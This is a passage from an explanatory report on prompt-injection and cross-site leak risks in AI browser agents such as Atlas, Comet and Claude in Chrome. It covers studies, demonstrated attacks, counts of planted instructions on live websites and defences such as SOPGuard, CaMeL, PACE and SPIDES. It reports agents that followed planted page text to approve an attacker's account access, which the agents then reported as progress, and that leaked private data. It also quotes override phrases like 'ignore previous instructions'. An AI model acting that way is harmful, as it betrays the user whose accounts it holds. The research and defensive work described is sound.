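Atlas in agent mode, Chrome, Claude and Comet created a way around the same-origin policy because their agents could read frames from other sites and type into pages. Edge's agent read every open tab without asking, but it could not act on a page, so it had no obvious way to pass the data on. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its agent received a page's text only when the user clicked a summarise button, and that text left out embedded frames.

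Asking permission to read other tabs gives the user some control, but none of the four riskier agents asked before reading an embedded frame. A user may not know that part of a page comes from another site. Because Anthropic built Claude in Chrome as a browser extension, it could also run its own scripts in any page or frame, which the researchers consider the most dangerous capability an agent could have.

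### One demonstrated theft and three possible ones

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in agent mode. The agent summarised a page, including an embedded frame from another site, and typed the summary into a form on the outer page. The form then submitted itself to the attacker's server. The same attack also let an embedded frame take data from the page around it.

A malicious advert inside a sensitive page is a more realistic threat than a malicious page that embeds a sensitive site. Many sensitive sites block other sites from displaying them in a frame, or don't recognise the user's login there, so a malicious page would have trouble embedding a bank account. A malicious advert on a webmail page would already be surrounded by the user's private messages.

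This was a simplified attack, and OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection. The other three agents refused the simple planted instructions, so the study shows only that theft would be possible if a better injection succeeded. The researchers also got Claude to follow instructions from an embedded frame and change a page, but only after the user confirmed the action.

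An agent's memory can also carry information from one site to another. When asked about Alice near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals she liked, drawing on past conversations and pages visited earlier. The researchers suggest that a phishing page could leave a false bank phone number in an agent's memory, and that the agent might later give it to the user. They did not carry out this attack, which would not require the agent to obey any command.

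### Leaks between sites visited in turn

An agent can carry data from one site to another without having both open at once, because its conversation history still contains what it read earlier. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called SOPBench.

The user first gives the agent an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as a bank, email or pharmacy account. The user then gives it another on a page that imitates X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where the attacker has planted text. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote on the second page the exact private data the attacker wanted. Nearly all the pages were synthetic, and none of the data reached a real service.

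Across all combinations of pages, hand-written attacks on Atlas with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 99 of 150 runs. On Comet, they succeeded in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused the simple instructions in the earlier study, so that refusal was weak evidence of safety.

Google Forms was the most dangerous destination. Atlas leaked the data there in 29 of 30 runs, and Comet leaked it in 28 with Claude and all 30 with Gemini. An attacker can own a form and write everything on it, but can only post on a site such as GitHub or Reddit. A request for personal details may also look normal on a form.

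These rates probably overstate the success of a typical attack, because the planted text asked for the information the user had just handled, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. But attackers can also improve their wording. On the open-source browser BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, hand-written attacks on the Reddit pages succeeded up to 42% of the time, depending on the type of private data. When software refined the text over several attempts, the attacks succeeded 31% to 73% of the time.

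Wang and colleagues also report leaks without an attacker. They placed a page with private information in a frame on another site's page, then asked the agent to summarise the whole page and type the summary into a text box on it. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame every time, because the request covered everything on the page. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites in turn and neither contained planted text.

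None of the five filters tested for detecting planted text had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. The guard model WARD, for example, missed at most 2% of the malicious pages but raised false alarms on 26% to 47% of clean ones.

### Checking text before the agent types it

Wang and colleagues' own defence, SOPGuard, applies the same-origin policy to what the agent types. It works in three steps:

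1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with a label for its origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which stored text it used. The new text inherits those labels.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, the software compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user.

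If O_x is the set of labels on text x, and the agent wants to type x into page k, SOPGuard asks the user when:

there is an origin o in O_x such that o ≠ o(k)

For example, an average the agent calculated from several bank payments would still carry the bank's label, so the software would stop the agent from typing that figure into a Reddit comment.

Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS reduced the leak rate in SOPBench to zero, both under attack and in ordinary use. Average scores on four sets of ordinary tasks fell by at most 0.8 points out of 100, and the tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The extra calls to the model also cost money.

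SOPGuard's result of zero leaks depends partly on how the researchers define a leak, because they don't count transfers the user approves. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people often missed or ignored security warnings and became less careful when asked for permission frequently. A user who approves every request would get little protection from SOPGuard.

The defence also relies on the model to trace where new text came from, and an attacker may be able to deceive the model. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 traced text accurately with data from up to ten sites, and attacks on the labelling raised the leak rate only slightly. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

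Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that needs no judgement from a model. An agent whose context contains material from one site could send requests only to that site, and an agent with material from two or more sites could send none. This would stop many leaks, but an agent that had compared fares on two airlines' sites could not then book a flight. SOPGuard would allow the booking, but it relies partly on the model and the user.

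### A summary that ends in an approval

SOPGuard checks text that the agent types, but one click can also give an attacker lasting access to an account. Outside applications often get that access when the account holder clicks an approval button on a consent screen. Criminals already trick people into approving malicious applications. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether a note on a web page could make an agent click the button.

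In the main scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note that the attacker added to the page presents an access review as a necessary step and links to a consent screen on another site. Although the task only requires reading, the agent follows the link, approves an outside application's access to the user's account and reports this as progress.

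In a second scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note includes a web address to register as a webhook, an address where a service automatically sends notices of account events. The agent registers it, and the attacker would receive the account's billing events.

Hossen compared the attacks with pages containing a harmless note and with tasks in which the user wanted the action. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

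| Situation | Defence | Action completed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's note | None | 73 of 73 |
| Attacker's note | Instruction in the agent's prompt | 7 of 10 |
| Attacker's note | Check by the service | 0 of 70 |
| Harmless note | Mostly the service's check | 0 of 92 |
| User requested the action | Check by the service | 73 of 73 |

The instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5 was that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The instruction seemed much more effective on an earlier version of the pages, where only one of ten attacks succeeded. That version marked the attacker's note as untrusted in the page's code and used standard terms for consent. A developer who tested the instruction only on those pages would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

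Hossen traces the failure to the confused deputy problem. The agent acts with the authority of the user's login, but a stranger chooses what it approves by leaving a note. The service receives a genuine form from the user's session, so it has no reason to refuse. Hossen's defence gives the service a list of what the user's task authorises before the agent starts, and the service rejects any other request.

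The agents still tried to complete the attack in all 70 runs with this defence, and some tried repeatedly. The list also has to name the account as well as the application. When the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to another, Claude submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, and the service rejected it because the requested account was not on the list. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference and did not submit the approval in any of its eight runs.

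Blocking the click did not entirely remove the danger, because in 49 of 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final answer listed the approval as a next step. A user who trusted that answer could grant the access themselves.

The perfect success rate comes from a narrow test in which each scenario used one direct, clearly visible note and the service never required the user to log in again before an approval. On the earlier pages, the same kind of attack worked in four of ten runs with GPT-5.4. A less direct note in small print worked in four of ten runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of ten with GPT-5.4.

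The defence was also easier to build for the experiment than it would be in practice, because the software that built the list recognised only the two forms of request used there. A real service would need a reliable list for requests in ordinary language, and would have to know that an agent was using the session. A company whose agents work only in its own applications could probably do this first.

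### What browser makers restrict and what risk they accept

Browser makers try to limit which sites their agents can reach and what the agents can do without asking. In December 2025, Google described a design for Chrome that restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. The design separates sites the agent can only read from those where it can also act, according to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing*. The browser can keep data from all other sites from reaching the model.

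In Chrome, a second model checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's goal. 9to5Google reports that this model receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot send it instructions directly. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message.

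Limiting the agent to relevant sites works only if the software judges relevance correctly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome makes this judgment and whether a malicious page could influence it. In their tests about two months after Google's announcement, Chrome's agent still read frames from other sites, although Google was introducing its agent features gradually.

OpenAI lets users run Atlas's agent without their logins, which prevents it from accessing their private accounts but also from doing many useful tasks. When the agent is logged in, it asks for confirmation before steps such as purchases. On sensitive sites, OpenAI requires the user to keep the tab active and watch the agent work. Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks, and warns users about the risk of letting it act freely.

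OpenAI's security chief recommended the logged-in mode mainly for well-defined tasks on very trusted sites, in a statement that Willison reproduced. This advice can be hard to follow because many trusted sites display text from strangers. For example, an attacker can post a comment on GitHub or send a message through Instagram.

None of these companies claims to have removed the risk. Google calls prompt injection an open challenge and aims to make attacks "difficult and costly". eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI compares it to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The companies accept the remaining risk because an agent that could not use the user's accounts would be much less useful. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are also under competitive pressure to release these browsers.

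Willison objects that several layers of defence can create a false sense of security if attacks remain possible, since someone will eventually get through. Roesner and Kohlbrenner go further, recommending in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now. That advice is easiest to justify for an agent with access to a bank or main email account, where one successful attack could do the user far more harm than the time saved is worth.

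## Attacks on released products and hidden instructions found on live websites

The advice to avoid agentic browsers rests mostly on experiments in which researchers attacked their own accounts. The evidence from outside the laboratory consists of counts of planted instructions on live websites, attacks that researchers have demonstrated on released products, and reports of harm to real users. There is least evidence of harm, which could mean that attackers have gained little so far or that successful attacks go unnoticed.

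### Counting instructions on live pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted commands, such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the 27,860 matches through automatic grouping and manual inspection. More than half were innocent, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

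Very few of these instructions came from the kind of attacker most experiments assume, someone who can only post a comment. Website operators wrote 80.6% of them, and another 17.6% were in material that outsiders publish on a platform, such as job adverts. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and other posts by visitors. However, the archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, where strangers' posts and messages are especially common.

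The researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows the apparent purposes of the instructions, some of which had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
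| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Abandon the current task for another |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Most of these instructions were aimed at programs that collect web content in bulk, not at personal assistants. Thirteen were written to extract data, nine of them targeting the system prompt and four targeting other secrets. A further 157 of the disruptive instructions contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained planted instructions then.

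Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models followed the planted instructions by asking 13 of them to summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest when software had reduced the page to plain text (3.9%) and lower when the models received the HTML or a structured snapshot of the page (1.1% each). Small open models given plain text had the highest rate of any group, 8.0%.

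Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers, so a richer view of the page seems to have protected the models here. Some of the difference arose because the HTML was often too long for a model to process, and 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error. But only 3.5% of the snapshot runs failed, and models given snapshots were still much less likely to follow the instruction than those given plain text. The experiment did not include complete agents, so it doesn't show how often a planted instruction would lead to a purchase or a stolen file.

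Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive. It used software to search for common phrases and its Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place, then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. One site was set up to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. It attributed most of what it found to individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks.

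Google also reported that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so it is hard to know how much the increase matters. The number could have risen from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

### What security companies found

Some of the live pages were clearly written to make money. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring data. They include pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation or buy running shoes. The report also examines a page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it.

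Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using hidden instructions on live websites. Its evidence shows the attackers' aims but not whether they succeeded, and the group knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled a deployed AI ad reviewer. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, and attempts to get past content moderation 9.5%.

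Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten instructions from live sites, with aims that included financial fraud and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. Forcepoint found them by searching for familiar phrases, so they show that such attempts exist but not how common they are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the Google and Forcepoint findings, describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. The rate is still low, at eight pages in a million, but an attacker doesn't need many pages if one of them attracts many agents.

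Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell defences, and the report from Palo Alto's Unit 42 recommends several of the company's products. Google sells AI models and makes a browser, so it has reasons to reassure people as well as to warn them. The study by Khodayari and colleagues is the only one of these with a published total and a test of whether models follow the planted instructions. They conclude, more moderately, that such instructions are widespread enough to deserve attention but not yet a dominant threat.

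### Web pages and emails that hijack released browsers

Demonstrations on released products are more alarming than the instructions on live pages. Perplexity's Comet browser was an early target, with attacks published in 2025 by both the browser company Brave and the security company LayerX. According to aicentral's *open sesame*, LayerX showed in October that instructions inside a web address could make Comet send out data from services the user had connected, without any visible sign. Perplexity initially decided that LayerX's report had no security impact.

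In June 2026, LayerX reported a broader attack on five agentic browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The attacker needed only a web page with a puzzle and a user who asked the agent to complete it. The puzzle's final steps sent the agent to the user's private GitHub repository to copy login credentials and give them to the attacker's page. The University of Washington researchers had warned about this kind of transfer between websites. All six products failed the test, which used a harmless file of credentials that LayerX had created.

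According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic issued a patch that did not work, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the versions it originally attacked were at least several months old when it published. It gave no success rates. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, relays the same account and says the magazine asked the vendors for comment, but includes no replies.

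The security company Zenity needed even less from the user. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity hijacked the agents in five major browsers, including Chrome and Edge, in a demonstration at the Black Hat USA conference in 2026. The attacker could send an email or a calendar invitation, or post a link on social media, and the victim did not have to click anything. CTech explains that the agent then followed the attacker's instructions with the user's identity, permissions and connected accounts. An attacker who knows someone's email address can easily get text into that person's inbox, so this attacker is a better example of an unprivileged adversary than one who has to attract the user to a particular website.

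### Attacks through a malicious extension

BragJack, which Gal Weizman of Forever Security published in September 2026, requires more access because the user must first install a malicious browser extension. The extension needs only ordinary permissions to change pages and network requests, according to Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026). It uses them to alter one of the AI company's own pages that is allowed to give the browser's agent commands, which lets the attacker send commands through that page.

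Weizman calls this prompt forcing, because the attacker gives the agent a prompt directly instead of hiding it in something the agent reads. Training a model to distrust web pages would not help, as with the group-chat messages that OpenClaw labelled as the user's.

The attack worked on Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and take screenshots. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports that the hijacked agent in Comet summarised the last five emails in a test account and sent the summary to another address. Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws in Chrome and Edge before Weizman published his work. He received $20,500 in rewards for reporting flaws in the five products.

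LayerX had found a related weakness in Claude's extension in May. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could give Claude malicious instructions. According to aicentral, this was possible because Claude's extension trusted every script running on claude.ai without checking who had put it there.

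Flaws like these are in ordinary code, so a company can often fix them by checking where a command came from. A model's judgement about an email is much harder to repair. That may be one reason Google and Microsoft could fix their BragJack flaws while Anthropic's patch for the puzzle attack failed, though these few cases don't establish a pattern.

### Harm to real users

Malicious extensions have already stolen data from real people. TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions* describes two that posed as AI sidebars and had about 900,000 users between them. Every 30 minutes, they sent the attackers' server the users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the addresses of all open tabs.

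Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes another campaign, which involved 30 extensions with more than 260,000 users. They also posed as AI assistants, and their operators could extract the text of any page a user was viewing, including pages that required a login. The Chrome Web Store had featured several of them. LayerX, which Akamai has since bought, first published the report.

The extensions' own code collected the data in both campaigns and no AI agent was deceived, so neither counts as confirmed harm from the attacks described so far. The campaigns do show that criminals have repeatedly persuaded large numbers of people to install a malicious extension, which makes BragJack's main requirement less reassuring. But an attacker with such an extension can already steal a great deal without using the agent.

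The published evidence on attacks that do deceive or take over an agent mostly does not show that anyone was harmed. None of the studies of live web pages identifies a user who lost money or data because an agent obeyed a planted instruction, although none was designed to look for victims. Xakep reports that no one had observed BragJack in real attacks, and the researchers' forged records had not appeared outside research by July 2026 either. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the harm from LayerX's puzzle attack as potential.

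### Little to gain, or hard to notice

Google says there have been few serious attacks because the effort outweighed the likely gain for attackers. Planting instructions used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. An instruction on a web page also works only if an agent with access to something worth stealing reads it. The people behind the fake AI sidebars did not face these uncertainties, and they got hundreds of thousands of users' data. Google expects serious attacks to become more common as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

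The other explanation is that victims and investigators miss the attacks. Because the agent uses the user's login, a bank or email service may record the theft as something the user did, and a user who discovers a strange payment might reasonably blame a stolen password. IANS reports that an attacker who hijacked Claude's extension could erase evidence. Xakep notes that BragJack works through the browser's legitimate AI component, which may make it harder for security software to detect.

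The searches of live pages scan text for known phrases, mostly in English, so they also can't detect many of the attacks that have worked in experiments, such as a forged sender name, a misleading icon or an app that changes the screen before a tap. A website can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a lower limit.

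For plain commands on public web pages, the first explanation has better support. Researchers examined more than a billion addresses and found very few attempts at theft, most of them crude. That result applies much less to email, private messages and shared documents, which outsiders can't search and where an attacker would naturally target a particular person. In those channels, a lack of reported victims is weak evidence of safety, especially if the agent keeps no record of what it read before it acted.

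## Systems that record where each piece of data came from and restrict what it can do

A record of what an agent read can help investigators after a theft, and software can also use it to stop harmful actions while the agent is working. Several recent systems label every piece of data with its source and apply fixed rules to the labels, so the user's safety depends much less on whether the model detects a lie.

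### Labels that follow the data

This technique is called information-flow control, and computer scientists worked out its basic theory in the 1970s. The software labels each value, passes the label on to anything the agent computes from that value, and checks the label before the value can affect the outside world. *Language-Based Agent Control*, a 2026 paper, describes labels that track which sources influenced the data (integrity) and who may see it (confidentiality).

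When an agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter label on both counts. If I is a value's integrity and R is the set of people or sites allowed to read it, then:

(I₁, R₁) combined with (I₂, R₂) = (trusted only if I₁ and I₂ are both trusted, R₁ ∩ R₂)

A summary of two confidential records can go only to someone who is allowed to read both. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies this rule so that an agent cannot remove a restriction by rewording the text.

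The check has to happen outside the model, because an attacker may have misled it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the checking software to a reference monitor, an idea from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor has to examine every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. The model can still propose any action, but the action runs only if the monitor allows it.

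### Sending a report to an address in an email

Suppose a user tells an agent to send the sales report to the company's auditor, whose new address is in an email from Priya. One model in the agent plans and calls tools, and a second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. Willison proposed this design in 2023.

1. The software labels the user's request as trusted.
2. The agent fetches Priya's email. The software labels the body as untrusted, because the sender controls it, and gives the planning model a placeholder instead of the text.
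3. The second model reads the body and extracts the address. The address inherits the untrusted label, and the planning model again gets only a placeholder.
4. The agent fetches the report, which the software labels as trusted and readable only by the company's staff.
5. The planning model proposes emailing the report to the address. The software fills in the placeholder and checks the labels before sending anything.

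Two rules block the email. The first allows only trusted data to determine a consequential action, and the recipient's address came from untrusted text. The second allows the report to go only to its permitted readers, who do not include the auditor.

The rules have blocked a legitimate request from the user. But the labels record only where an address came from, so they can't distinguish the auditor's address from one an attacker might have planted in the same email. An exception for this task would let anyone who could get text into that email choose who received the report.

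The other ways to permit the request also have drawbacks. The software could trust emails from authenticated colleagues, but Priya may have pasted in a stranger's text. It could allow only saved contacts, but the auditor's address is new. It could show the user the address and ask for approval, but the user may not know the correct address, which is why they told the agent to look it up. Asking is probably still the best option, because a careful user could call the auditor to check, whereas an ordinary agent would send the report without any warning.

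### CaMeL: planning before reading

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of each value, and checks the security rules before every tool call. The program is complete before the agent reads any outside text, so a command planted in that text cannot add a step.

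According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Its developers found that private data could leak through side channels. For example, if the program's visible steps depend on a private value, an observer can learn something about the value without receiving it.

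CaMeL works poorly when the agent has to read something to find out what to do next. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks. CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of tasks with any of three models, while undefended agents completed 63% to 75%. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but Choi and colleagues also saw a large drop with CaMeL's strict mode. The 77% is therefore a poor guide to how CaMeL would perform on other tasks.

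CaMeL's main results come from a fixed set of attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues think researchers should test such systems with adaptive attacks before being confident in them. The team tried one on Progent, which uses rules to limit tool calls, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging but limited, because the team used one hand-written attack template and one weak model.

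### PACE: checking each call against the request

PACE, from October 2026, lets the agent read and plan as usual, then makes two checks on each tool call just before it runs.

The first follows the data. The software builds a graph of how values have moved between tools, files and memory. It treats anything from a web page, tool result, tool description or memory record as untrusted, and separately marks secrets such as passwords. If a path leads from untrusted or secret data to a potentially harmful action, the software looks for the cheapest way to cut it. Earlier calls have already happened, so it can only block the new call or remove the affected inputs:

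cost of the cut = min(cost of blocking the call, cost of removing every affected input)

Removing the inputs is rarely enough, because the untrusted data may also have influenced the model's decision to make the call. In practice, this check mostly blocks calls.

The second check compares the call's effects with what the user authorised. The software turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, with limits such as which resources and inputs the call may use and how much it may spend. Planted text cannot extend the list because the software builds it only from the request. If the first check blocks a call but the second approves it, PACE lets the call through.

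That exception makes PACE much more useful but weakens its guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that a version without the exception keeps known data paths separate, but all of their experiments used the version with it.

They tested PACE on eight existing benchmarks with three models. The table shows the AgentDojo results for whichever type of attack worked best.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PACE | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PACE |
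|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

Across the benchmarks, PACE had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons, and it reduced task completion by at most 2.92 percentage points. But the attack success rates without any defense are surprisingly high. When Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an older model, AgentDojo's planted commands almost never worked, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way. The small drop in task completion is also uncertain, because on a subset of 60 AgentDyn cases, PACE cut Qwen's task completion from 66.7% to 33.3%.

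Li and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. For each of 30 AgentDojo cases, a model rewrote the planted text for up to 50 attempts, using feedback that included PACE's decisions. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

All 30 cases in the adaptive test had attack goals that the user's request did not authorise, which is where PACE should be strongest. When the researchers checked all 629 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo, 254 (about 40%) passed the authorisation check. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay a bill has authorised a payment, and an attacker may only need to change who receives it. The adaptive test did not cover those combinations. The paper also does not report the total time or money PACE adds.

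### SPIDES: labels for parts of a web page

Browser agents are harder to protect this way because a web page mixes text from many sources, and a click can do almost anything. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem by having website operators label the parts of their pages. A shop would mark its prices as trusted, its customers' reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The software accepts labels only from sites on a list the user keeps, and treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

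The agent sees a text version of the page in which placeholders replace untrusted or confidential parts. It can have a second model process the hidden text or reveal the text to itself. Revealing untrusted text makes the agent's whole context untrusted from then on.

SPIDES then applies two rules to the agent's actions:

- The trusted-action rule requires that no untrusted data is in the agent's context or in the action's inputs.
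- The permitted-flow rule requires that the destination site is an authorised reader of all the data the action might carry.

A click or form submission on a listed site must satisfy the first rule, because the user may be logged in there. Typing without submitting, or clicking on an unlisted site, only has to satisfy one of the two rules. The software asks the user to approve any action that doesn't meet these requirements, and it always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

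To test SPIDES, the researchers built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are designed to trigger an unauthorised action and half to leak data. The overall rates in the table are weighted averages of the paper's results for each kind of attack and task.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SPIDES | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
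|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 0% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 0% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 0% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 0% | 58.2% | 67.1% |

In 50 of the 56 attacks, once the planted command reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's, so the undefended rates do not measure how easily these models follow planted commands. This test is harsher than an adaptive attack, since no wording could control the model more completely. The two Opus models completed more tasks with SPIDES partly because hiding credentials and phishing messages prevented some safety refusals.

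The other six attacks used false data with fixed wording, so the researchers did not test an attacker who adapts the data. A simpler defence hid untrusted text from the main model but let it use short answers extracted from that text, without tracking them. This defence stopped every planted command but let through 43% to 63% of the false-data attacks, which shows why tracking data matters.

SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model. It also averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task. SOPGuard, which mainly polices transfers between sites, averaged 0.22, but 53% to 73% of the attacks succeeded against it.

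### Who writes the labels and rules

These systems move the difficult judgements from the model to whoever writes the labels and rules. In SPIDES, that includes the operator of every site the user trusts. Zverev and colleagues reply that the labels resemble accessibility information, which many sites already provide. But *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* found that this information is often missing.

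Missing labels are dangerous in SPIDES because the software treats an unlabelled part of a listed site as trusted and public. If a shop on the user's list forgot to label its reviews, a planted command in a review would reach the agent as trusted text. Treating unlabelled text as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then need approval for most actions on sites that had not added labels. PACE, by contrast, refuses any tool call whose inputs nobody has defined.

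Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems trust whatever the user types, but a user may paste in text from a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat assigning the first label as part of what the whole system has to trust.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Labels only get stricter as an agent combines more data, so after enough reading, nearly everything may be off limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. PACE's results show how severe it can be. On AgentDyn, its data-path check found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%), and using that check alone reduced task completion from 66.7% to zero. On a subset of AgentDojo, using it alone reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%.

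Checking effects against the user's request worked much better. This check alone stopped every attack on the same AgentDojo subset, and the agent completed 64.6% of its tasks. In PACE, it was therefore more useful to know what the user had authorised than everything that might have influenced the agent.

Hiding text until the agent needs it delays new restrictions, and SPIDES kept task completion fairly high this way. But agents still revealed hidden text about one to three times per task, and each reveal of untrusted text further restricted what the agent could do for the rest of the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much one value influenced another, or looser restrictions for documents with a verified signature. Estimating influence would replace a firm guarantee with a judgement about how much influence is acceptable.

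### Approvals that nobody reads

When a rule blocks something the user wants, these systems often ask the user for approval. SPIDES was tested with an ideal user who approved legitimate requests and refused those an attacker had influenced. Real users are less reliable. At 1.84 approvals per task, someone who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests, nearly all harmless.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also warns in its June 2026 brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that approval steps that users click through may create only the illusion of oversight. Fewer approval requests would help, but a zero attack rate that depends on a perfect user should not be read as a prediction for ordinary users.

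### Labels on a screenshot

An email tool has a separate field for the recipient, so a rule can refer to it. An agent that works from screenshots can only take actions such as clicking at certain coordinates, and the same click could log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen at that point. Foerster and colleagues conclude that rules based on what a tool does do not transfer to such agents. SPIDES avoids the problem by giving the agent a text version of the page instead of screenshots.

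Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL's planning. The planning model never sees the screen, so it writes a program that covers many possible situations in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is open. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld.

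A planted command cannot add a step to this program, but a fake cookie notice can still make the agent take the wrong branch. The labels also don't show whether the screen has changed since the screenshot, so such an agent would still need to check the screen just before each click.

### Giving the agent less authority

Companies can reduce the harm from a misled agent without tracking every value. The Frontier Model Forum recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task strictly requires. Its brief describes several ways to do this:

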